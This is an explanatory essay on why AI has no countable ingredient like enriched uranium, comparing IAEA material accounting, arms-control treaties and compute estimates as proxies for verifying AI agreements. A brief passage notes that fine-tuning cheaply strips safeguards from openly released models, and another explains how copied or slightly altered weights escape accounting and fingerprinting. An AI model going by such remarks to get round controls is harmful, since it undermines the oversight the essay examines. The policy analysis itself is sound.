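# Why AI has nothing like enriched uranium to count, and what an inspector could measure instead

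## What nuclear inspectors count, and how an AI model is made

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body within the United Nations system, uses declarations, measurements, seals and inspections to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These nuclear safeguards are the most developed example of verification in international politics. In recent years politicians, company executives and researchers have asked whether a similar system could check agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), such as a limit on the size of the systems anyone may train. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable, citing differences in the technology, in enforceability and in the role of states.

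The technical difference that matters most to an inspector is that a nuclear bomb needs a known amount of a rare material that instruments can measure, while AI development has no such ingredient. Anyone checking an AI agreement would have to rely on measurable proxies for what a system can do. These could include the computing used to make a model, stocks of specialised chips, the electricity a data centre draws, developers' own reports, and tests of the finished model. Judging these proxies requires some idea of how nuclear accounting works and where it falls short of its own goals.

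### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

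Under the procedure set out in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a state first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where. For each plant, the state also supplies a design questionnaire covering the layout, the flow of material and the methods of measurement. The agency then divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones for which inspectors can establish what comes in, what goes out and what stays. Within each zone, the agency picks the points where the material will be measured.

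From there the method resembles the stocktaking of a warehouse. The plant's operator measures everything on hand, which gives the opening stock. It then records every addition (deliveries, or plutonium that a reactor produces) and every removal (shipments, measured waste, radioactive decay). At the end of the period, usually a year, it measures everything again. The balance is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

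Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If it finds only 590 kg at the end of the year, 10 kg are unaccounted for.

Inspectors check these accounts, which the state draws up. They compare the plant's records with what the state has reported, count containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation from others with detectors, and send samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. The IAEA developed these independent checks slowly. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, trace them back to 1969, when the IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel), at West Valley in New York State. Its inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings. Much of the procedure came from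 commerce. Power companies that sent fuel to West Valley wanted proof of how much plutonium it had yielded, and the monitors they hired had begun sending samples to outside laboratories, a practice the IAEA later adopted.

The meaning of a non-zero balance depends on the form of the material. Reactor fuel assemblies are separate objects that an inspector can count, so their balance should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. For liquids, gases and powders, the agency expects some discrepancy because every measurement carries an error. The discrepancy is occasionally negative, which means the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

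Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows only whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it. If nobody has, the inspector doesn't have to measure the contents again. Many utilities now run a power reactor for 18 months or so between refuellings, so an annual check can fall when nobody can look into the core. If the seal has stayed in place since the previous check, the inspectors accept the operator's list of the fuel inside and examine the fuel itself when the core next opens. The agency calls this unbroken chain "continuity of knowledge". If the chain breaks, the old measurement no longer shows what is there, and inspectors have to measure again.

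Some plants need inspectors on site all the time. Ehinger and Johnson report that the Tokai reprocessing plant in Japan, which had a capacity of about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, had one inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever it was running, and more for a monthly check of the stock. Krawec adds that the agency compares all this with news reports, scientific papers, trade data and information that states volunteer about one another. To go undetected, a false declaration then has to agree with several sources that the state does not control.

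### Significant quantities and detection times

The IAEA uses a measure called the significant quantity to judge how large a gap in the balance sheet should cause alarm. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in processing and manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

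The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming the state has already built and tested the weapon's other parts. These estimates determine how often the agency inspects. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the resulting goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the agency.

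| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | three months |
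| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share from the 0.7% found in nature. The agency's detection goals are looser than they look, because a state that diverted plutonium metal could in principle finish its weapon parts before the month allowed for detection is up. The agency may also allow itself more time in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

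The IAEA lists several ways an operator could try to divert nuclear material without being caught. The operator can overstate what it shipped or threw away, borrow material from another plant during an inspection, put dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, or obstruct the inspectors. It can also take amounts small enough to fall within the expected discrepancy, which the agency calls diversion into "material unaccounted for". Detecting this last method depends on keeping the measurement error small.

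### Measurement error at a large plant

The IAEA expects an enrichment plant to close its material balance to within 0.2%, a plant making plutonium fuel to within 0.5%, and a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel to within 1%. For stored waste, the figure is 25%.

The one per cent applies to everything that passes through a plant, and modern plants handle a lot of plutonium. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, about the amount Lyman assumes for the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, one per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 10 kg missing from the imaginary plant described earlier could therefore be a stolen bomb's worth of plutonium, or there could have been no loss.

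The 80 kg figure is only the standard deviation, the typical size of the error, so the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger. To keep false alarms at an honest plant to no more than 5%, an inspectorate has to set its alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would then trigger the alarm only half the time, since errors lower the measured figure as often as they raise it. Inspectors can be 95% sure of detecting a loss only if it exceeds the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, which makes the total 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg. Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 with a slightly smaller throughput and got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Japan's power companies expect less plutonium from the plant, 6.6 tonnes a year at full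 capacity according to SRS Watch (2023). At that rate, the standard deviation is 66 kg and the reliably detectable loss is about 217 kg, which is still 27 significant quantities.

The same formula gives a different result for a small plant. A German facility at Karlsruhe, which the IAEA safeguarded in the 1970s and 1980s, produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 3 kg, and the smallest loss inspectors could detect with confidence is about 10 kg, close to the goal. The method was sound in principle, but plants grew too large for it to come close to the goal.

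Drawing up the balance more often partly solves this problem. In a month the 8-tonne plant handles about 670 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of some 22 kg. Tokai has worked with monthly balances since 1991. This estimate is optimistic, because a running plant always holds some plutonium in pipes, pumps and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly. Some errors also persist from month to month, since an instrument that reads low in January will probably read low in February. A thief could also try to avoid detection by taking a little every month.

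Ehinger and Johnson give examples of how such persistent errors arise. At Karlsruhe, the operator filtered its samples before analysing them, so it never measured the plutonium in undissolved fragments of fuel. At Rokkasho, engineers work out the contents of a tank from the pressure needed to push air bubbles out of tubes in the liquid. During testing, they found that protective sheaths around the tubes trapped the bubbles and distorted the readings in the most important tank, where they measure the dissolved fuel as it enters the process. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

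Nuclear plants have had discrepancies of many bombs' worth of material, and operators and inspectors have taken years to resolve them. Lyman, a critic of the industry at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes several cases. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, the unexplained amount had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Most of it seemed to be powder stuck to the equipment, but the instrument for measuring that powder was uncertain by about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. Even if the measured powder had exactly matched the unexplained amount, one significant quantity could still have been missing. The operator spent $100 million replacing the sealed cabinets in which it handled the plutonium before it could report, in late 1996, that the gap was below 10 kg. In 2005, a broken pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, turned out to have leaked solution containing an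 estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The accounts showed the first sign of the leak, about eight months after it began.

Lyman chose these cases to make a point, and he does not report that anyone stole or diverted plutonium in any of them. But they show that the accounts alone cannot meet the one-month goal at a large plant. Cameras, seals, tank monitoring and night-shift inspectors make up part of the shortfall by watching for the removal itself, since the balance cannot show the loss in time.

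### Iraq and Iran

All this concerns plants that inspectors know about and can enter. Two cases show what happens when either condition fails.

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings on a site that the IAEA had been visiting for years. The accounts of declared material had not revealed the programme because Iraq had left it out of them.

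This led the agency to distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything stated is true, and a complete one, which omits nothing. Any inspectorate has to make the same distinction. In 1993 the IAEA began reforms aimed at completeness, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states adopt separately. A state that accepts it must report much more than its nuclear material, including exports of specified equipment, and must admit inspectors to more places. The agency will declare that all the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if that country has a protocol in force. Lyman cites the IAEA's head of safeguards as conceding that even these extra powers could not guarantee the discovery of every hidden site.

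In Iran the difficulty is the reverse, because inspectors had found and measured the material and then lost track of it. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at about 440 kg before June 2025. That stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors.

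By November 2025, inspectors were back at many of Iran's undamaged facilities, the IAEA (2025) told its board. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026. Since that month, inspectors have carried out on-site checks only at the Bushehr power plant, according to a statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. They have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The agency also does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

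The dispute was still deadlocked at the end of November 2026. In September the IAEA's board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The four Western governments complained that the agency had gone a year and a half without continuity of knowledge of the stockpile (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*). Iran, supported by Russia and China, answered that inspections could resume fully only once the attacks and threats had stopped. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation repeated that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the agency condemned the strikes (Savage Minds, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

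The agency cannot tell whether Iran has diverted any material, and none of this is evidence that it has. The agency's figure of 440 kg is for a day in June 2025. Inspectors need access to count even a countable material, so better instruments alone would not bring the figure up to date.

### Arms control between rival states

Safeguards cover civilian material, mostly in states that have given up the option of nuclear weapons. They have never covered the weapons programmes of states that kept the option. Ehinger and Johnson note that the big American reprocessing plants at Hanford and Savannah River, and their counterparts in Britain, France and Russia, worked for the military and were not subject to IAEA inspection.

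The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used a different kind of verification for their arsenals, in which each side inspected the other. Their treaties limited objects large enough to find and count: missiles, launchers and bombers. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The two sides exchanged lists, notified each other of movements, watched from satellites and sent inspectors to compare particular bases with the lists. Neither had to let the other measure the plutonium or other material inside a warhead. Parties to nuclear test bans look for explosions instead, mainly by recording the tremors that underground tests send through the earth, and they can do much of this from outside the country concerned. In the talks that led to the partial test ban of 1963, negotiators argued bitterly over how faint a tremor they could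 tell from an earthquake.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, based on factors such as the number of mechanisms, how far inspectors could go, and whether inspections were automatic or the inspected party could refuse them. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF treaty on medium-range missiles (54). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came next, with 49. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed system of verification, scored 19.

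The researchers chose the score's weights themselves, and the score measures what a treaty provides for, not how many cheats it would catch. Their explanation is still plausible. Danger alone did not produce strict inspection, since the ban on biological weapons lacks it. The two superpowers had the same reason to demand access and the same ability to insist on it, and each could offer the other the access it wanted for itself. Such bargains can end when the politics change. The United States left the Iran deal, and the attempt to renew New START failed.

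The same distinction applies to AI. A worldwide rule for commercial developers would need something like safeguards, with a neutral inspectorate and routine declarations. A limit between two rival powers, each suspicious of the other's military, would look more like New START.

### How developers make an AI model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights, commonly hundreds of billions of them. To set the weights, a developer needs AI chips, data and algorithms. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running models. The data is mostly text, computer code and images. The algorithms are the methods the chips use to adjust the weights in response to the data. Better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same amount of arithmetic, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency.

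A training run adjusts the model's weights, using thousands of chips in a data centre for weeks or months. The software gives the model a piece of text and has it predict the next word. It calculates how far off the prediction was and how much each weight contributed, then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually then train the model further on selected examples and on problems whose answers a program can check.

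One operation of this arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called a FLOP (floating-point operation). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup>, or a million billion, FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Because developers use many types of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two.

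Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. Running the model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Inference also needs chips, often the same ones used for training. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a developer with millions of users may use more compute for inference than for the training run. Many recent models also compute for longer on hard problems to answer them better.

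## Why no ingredient of AI can be counted like enriched uranium

Nuclear inspectors spend most of their effort tracking uranium and plutonium, rather than physicists or bomb designs. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that obtaining uranium or plutonium fit for a weapon is the hardest step in making one, while designing and assembling the device is relatively simple. Both materials are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

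Six properties of this material, known as fissile material, help an inspector:

- Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without it.
- It is hard to make. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes a specialised industrial plant.
- A roughly fixed amount is enough for a bomb, which is why 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 can serve as an alarm level.
- Nobody can copy it. Anyone who wants another 25 kg has to produce it or take it from an existing stock, which then shrinks by 25 kg.
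- It gives off radiation that detectors can pick up.
- Its composition shows how close it is to use in a weapon. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons normally use about 90%, and a laboratory can measure the difference.

The last property has limits. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see a sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes, since a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. But some countries separate plutonium for civilian fuel, which is the purpose of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. An inspector can tell the materials apart, but usually only by entering the plant and taking samples.

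No ingredient of AI has all six properties:

| | Essential? | Hard to make or obtain? | Fixed amount enough? | Impossible to copy? | Emits a signature? | Dangerous kind recognisable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | yes | yes | roughly | yes | yes | yes, from a sample |
| Data | yes | partly | no | no | no | sometimes |
| Algorithms | yes | partly | no | no | no | rarely |
| Skilled people | yes | yes | no | yes, but they can teach others | no | no |
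| Chips | yes | yes | no | yes | in bulk: heat and power use | no |
| Electricity | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Weights | yes | only the first time | no | no | no | partly, by testing the model |

Developers need enormous amounts of data, but much of it comes from the public internet, and training on it doesn't use it up. A training set of 15 trillion word fragments, the units in which models process text, takes up some 60 terabytes at about four characters per fragment, and fits on three large hard drives. An inspector who found the drives would learn little, because the same text could train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Some collections, such as laboratory data on lethal viruses, would reveal more, but they are also much smaller and so easier to hide.

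Algorithms are even harder to track, since an important improvement may be a page of mathematics or a few hundred lines of code. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay, contrasts technical knowledge, which people can copy and share indefinitely, with the finite raw materials of nuclear technology. (The scarce material is enriched uranium rather than the ore, which is fairly common.) Gains in algorithmic efficiency also change what any count of compute means.

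Skilled people take years to train and nobody can duplicate them, but they spread what they know when they change employers, publish papers and teach. They also work at many different companies. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms around the world built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. AI Frontiers points out that a country with more physics PhDs would find it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, yet no one regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

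Electricity is easy to measure, but a data centre runs on the same electricity as an aluminium smelter. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

### Copying the weights

The weights are the nearest thing in AI to a finished weapon. They are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, electricity and salaries, and whoever has them can use the model without repeating the training. They would also be the hardest ingredient for an inspector to account for.

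A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Someone could send it to another continent in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

Suppose inspectors tried to account for such a file the way they do for plutonium. On 1 January the laboratory has one copy. In March an employee copies it onto a drive and takes the drive home. On 31 December the laboratory still has one copy. Opening stock plus recorded additions, minus recorded removals and closing stock, comes to zero, the same figure an honest laboratory would show.

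Nuclear accounting works because any material a thief takes must be missing from the plant, though at Rokkasho measurement errors can hide the loss. A computer can check a model's weights without measurement error by comparing two files bit by bit, but finding the original intact is no evidence against theft, because copying leaves it in place.

Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the file containing a model's weights, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the fingerprint matched on their next visit, they would know that nobody had altered the file, as with an intact seal. This would only cover the copy they inspected. It would also be a poor way to find other copies, because changing a single weight out of 500 billion gives the file a new fingerprint while the model behaves as before.

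Disarmament would be just as hard to check. South Africa built six nuclear warheads and later dismantled them, according to a September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian. The uranium remained, and inspectors could measure it. If a developer promised to destroy a model, it could wipe every disk at its declared sites, and inspectors still could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

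Some developers give their models' weights away. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best. Users can then cheaply remove the developer's safeguards with a little extra training, known as fine-tuning. By contrast, a country that helps another start a nuclear programme has to send reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing. Two experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* wrote that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a general and improvable capability.

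A copy of the weights is useless without computers to run it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model in this example would need 13 of them just to hold its weights. Thirteen chips are easy to hide, but serving millions of users takes far more, and training a rival model from scratch takes thousands. Large numbers of chips are therefore the most promising thing for an inspector to look for.

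### The dispute over chips

Supporters of compute governance want to regulate AI through the hardware developers need for it. Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Sastry and others, gives three reasons why compute is a better target than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect it, since large training runs need physical installations that use a lot of power. Governments can keep it from particular buyers through export controls and licences. Analysts can also quantify it by expressing the work chips do in FLOP.

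Even Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, accept part of this case. A large language model requires advanced chips, much as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Few states can enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and few organisations have the compute for the largest models. They say the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of compute. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips.

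Baker goes further and argues that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty need not be harder than checking a nuclear one. He limits the claim to industrial-scale training and a method that relies on mechanisms built into the chips to show what the chips have been doing. He compares each likely obstacle with one that arms control has already overcome.

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because states might not want to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations suggest that AI inspections would cost no more, and be no more disruptive, than the inspections states already accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would also lack legal precedents, but nuclear inspectorates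 once did too, and they built them up by starting small. They inspected only research reactors before they inspected all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

Baker asks for considerable preparation. Engineers would have to find affordable, tamper-resistant ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would have to set up a partial system early, with powers they could quickly extend. Nobody should be able to get around the rules by using ordinary commercial chips. Three years later, Ansari still classed tamper-resistant on-chip FLOP counters as needing research and development. He cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into wide enough use.

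The opposing essay in AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input from which governments can exclude others. It describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Chips come closest, the essay concedes, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips into China despite tight controls. A few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the supply chain for now, but Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Many military and commercial users may also be satisfied with freely available models a little behind the best, and would then have less need for large stocks of controlled chips.

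Much of this is an argument against trying to keep chips out of a country. Checking an agreement is less demanding in this respect, because the parties could own as many chips as the agreement allowed, from any supplier, as long as the inspectors knew about them. A Chinese factory that reported its output would be no more of a problem than a Taiwanese one. Smuggling would still matter, because inspectors could find every declared chip in its place and overlook a secret data centre using undeclared ones, much as the IAEA overlooked Iraq's enrichment programme. Ansari accepts that chip manufacturing won't stay concentrated but concludes, contrary to AI Frontiers, that work on verification is urgent.

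A harder objection is that chips serve every purpose. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI, and that nuclear technology has relatively few uses while AI is entering almost every part of the economy. Uranium also has peaceful uses, as supporters of the analogy can point out, and inspectors let power stations keep running. But inspectors can return to a power station and confirm that the uranium is still there and that nobody has enriched it further, whereas a chip looks the same after training a dangerous model as it does after a year of weather forecasts.

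An inspector who counts chips learns little about how they were used. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days could perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Their owner could use all of that to train one large model, divide it among 20 smaller ones, or train nothing and use the chips to answer customers' questions. In each case the inspector would find the same 10,000 chips, all available for another 100 days.

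Chips therefore resemble the centrifuges that enrich uranium more than the uranium itself. Counting them is still useful. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited centrifuges, and a count of AI chips similarly gives an upper limit on the computing their owner can do. The owner of 10,000 H100s, for example, cannot complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days. In Iran, however, inspectors also measured the uranium that came out of the centrifuges. Chips produce a file of weights, which inspectors can't keep accounts of, so Baker's proposal depends on checking what the chips have done. That takes much more than counting them.

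Even a reliable ceiling has to be set somewhere, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". The IAEA's figure of 8 kg for plutonium is based on what it takes to build a bomb, but the physics of computing has no comparable threshold. AI Frontiers observes that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. AI becomes more useful gradually, as its performance improves. The essay allows that a future superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, might suddenly give its owner a lasting advantage, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. Lawmakers have picked thresholds anyway. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

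On balance, the critics are right that chips are not equivalent to enriched uranium, but chips are still the best physical substitute available, as supporters argue. The supporters' case is strongest for limiting very large training runs, which need thousands of chips running for weeks, and much weaker for limiting what people do with existing models.

### Between nuclear and biological weapons

Almost every military technology has a peaceful counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and foreign policy, uses the work of the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain how a technology affects the chances of agreement. In their account, the effect depends on how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use, and how deeply the technology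 is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

The first question determines how closely inspectors need to look, and the second how many unrelated secrets they will see when they do. The combinations have led to different kinds of agreement:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: binding limits, at first checked from a distance | Warships and aircraft: limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
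| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Biotechnology and anti-satellite weapons: no agreement, or one without inspectors |

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because both programmes used the same rockets and launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it kept its long-range missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads. American analysts could now distinguish the two in satellite pictures. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

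Nuclear plants remain hard to judge from outside because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. But they are isolated from the rest of the economy, so an inspector who visits an enrichment plant learns very little about the country's tanks or car industry. This helps explain why so many governments let the IAEA in.

Biotechnology does badly on both questions. The War on the Rocks article gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a building that may also contain valuable trade secrets. Accounting for the material would hardly help, because a laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from a tiny sample. No amount of bacteria therefore corresponds to the 8 kg of plutonium, and the theft of a few drops would be too small to measure.

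The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no standing inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. The Soviet Union joined the convention but ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Diplomats spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001. War on the Rocks attributes the failure partly to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

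An AI model is close to the biological case. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and that it has no separate "mode" for each use. Like bacteria, a model can also be multiplied from a single sample, but faster and without a laboratory.

The large computing clusters that produce the most advanced models are closer to the nuclear case. A cluster of thousands of chips is an industrial installation that needs power and cooling and depends on a few suppliers, which makes it much easier to find than a biological laboratory. But a War on the Rocks article points out that a single cluster may handle commercial products, intelligence analysis and military projects, so an inspector there would see far more unrelated secrets than at an enrichment plant. The article concludes that advanced computing "sits uneasily"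 between fixed missiles and biotechnology.

Vaynman and Volpe were more pessimistic, and expected insurmountable obstacles to international controls on military AI. They were considering software inside military systems, whose purpose might be evident only from its code. They also left microprocessors out of their comparison of weapons technologies because a component is not itself a weapon. Their conclusion is therefore a stronger argument against a treaty on military software than against one on large training runs.

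The example of chemistry suggests that their scheme does not always hold. Chemistry has many civilian uses, and a nerve gas factory can look like a pesticide factory, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate. Baker names it as one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that require verification. States have since abandoned the other, which covered conventional forces in Europe. Most armed forces relied little on chemical weapons, so inspections put fewer military secrets at risk, and chemical companies obtained limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. An AI treaty might copy those limits, but it would have to deal with armed forces that want AI for intelligence, logistics and autonomous weapons.

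Some critics of the nuclear analogy would therefore regulate what states do and leave the technology alone. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet warships without limiting the ships themselves. Inspectors don't have to count anything under such rules, but a violation may be discovered only after it has done damage. Klyman and Piliero also suggest adapting the agreement's system of advance warnings so that states announce large training runs. An inspector would again need to measure compute to check whether a state had announced them all.

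## Estimating training compute, and how well it predicts ability

An inspector can estimate how much computing went into training a model either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used to train it.

### From the model, or from the chips

Developers call the word fragments in their training text tokens. For each token, the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and tracing the error back to the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes about six operations per weight per token:

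training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Counting all the weights would give a figure 18 times too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the model's training compute at 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

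The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Chips fall well short of their peak speed over a long run because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and because some break down. An H100 with a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, averaging 40% of that for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), would perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 32,000 of these chips, or half as many for twice as long.

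*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that developers use the model-based method, because they know the model's design and the amount of data before training starts. An outsider will more often have to use the hardware method. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's code or data. An inspector can also check one estimate against the other. A developer that declared a run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but kept 32,000 H100s busy for 90 days, would have to explain what the other 97% of the computing was for.

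### How large the errors are

Estimates made from complete records have modest errors, because the numbers of weights and tokens are known exactly. The factor of six leaves out only some of the arithmetic, mainly the comparison of each token with the others in a long text.

The number format also complicates the estimate. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $70 million at a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call optimistic. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same run at the same price would cost about $125 million. A treaty has to define which operations count. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

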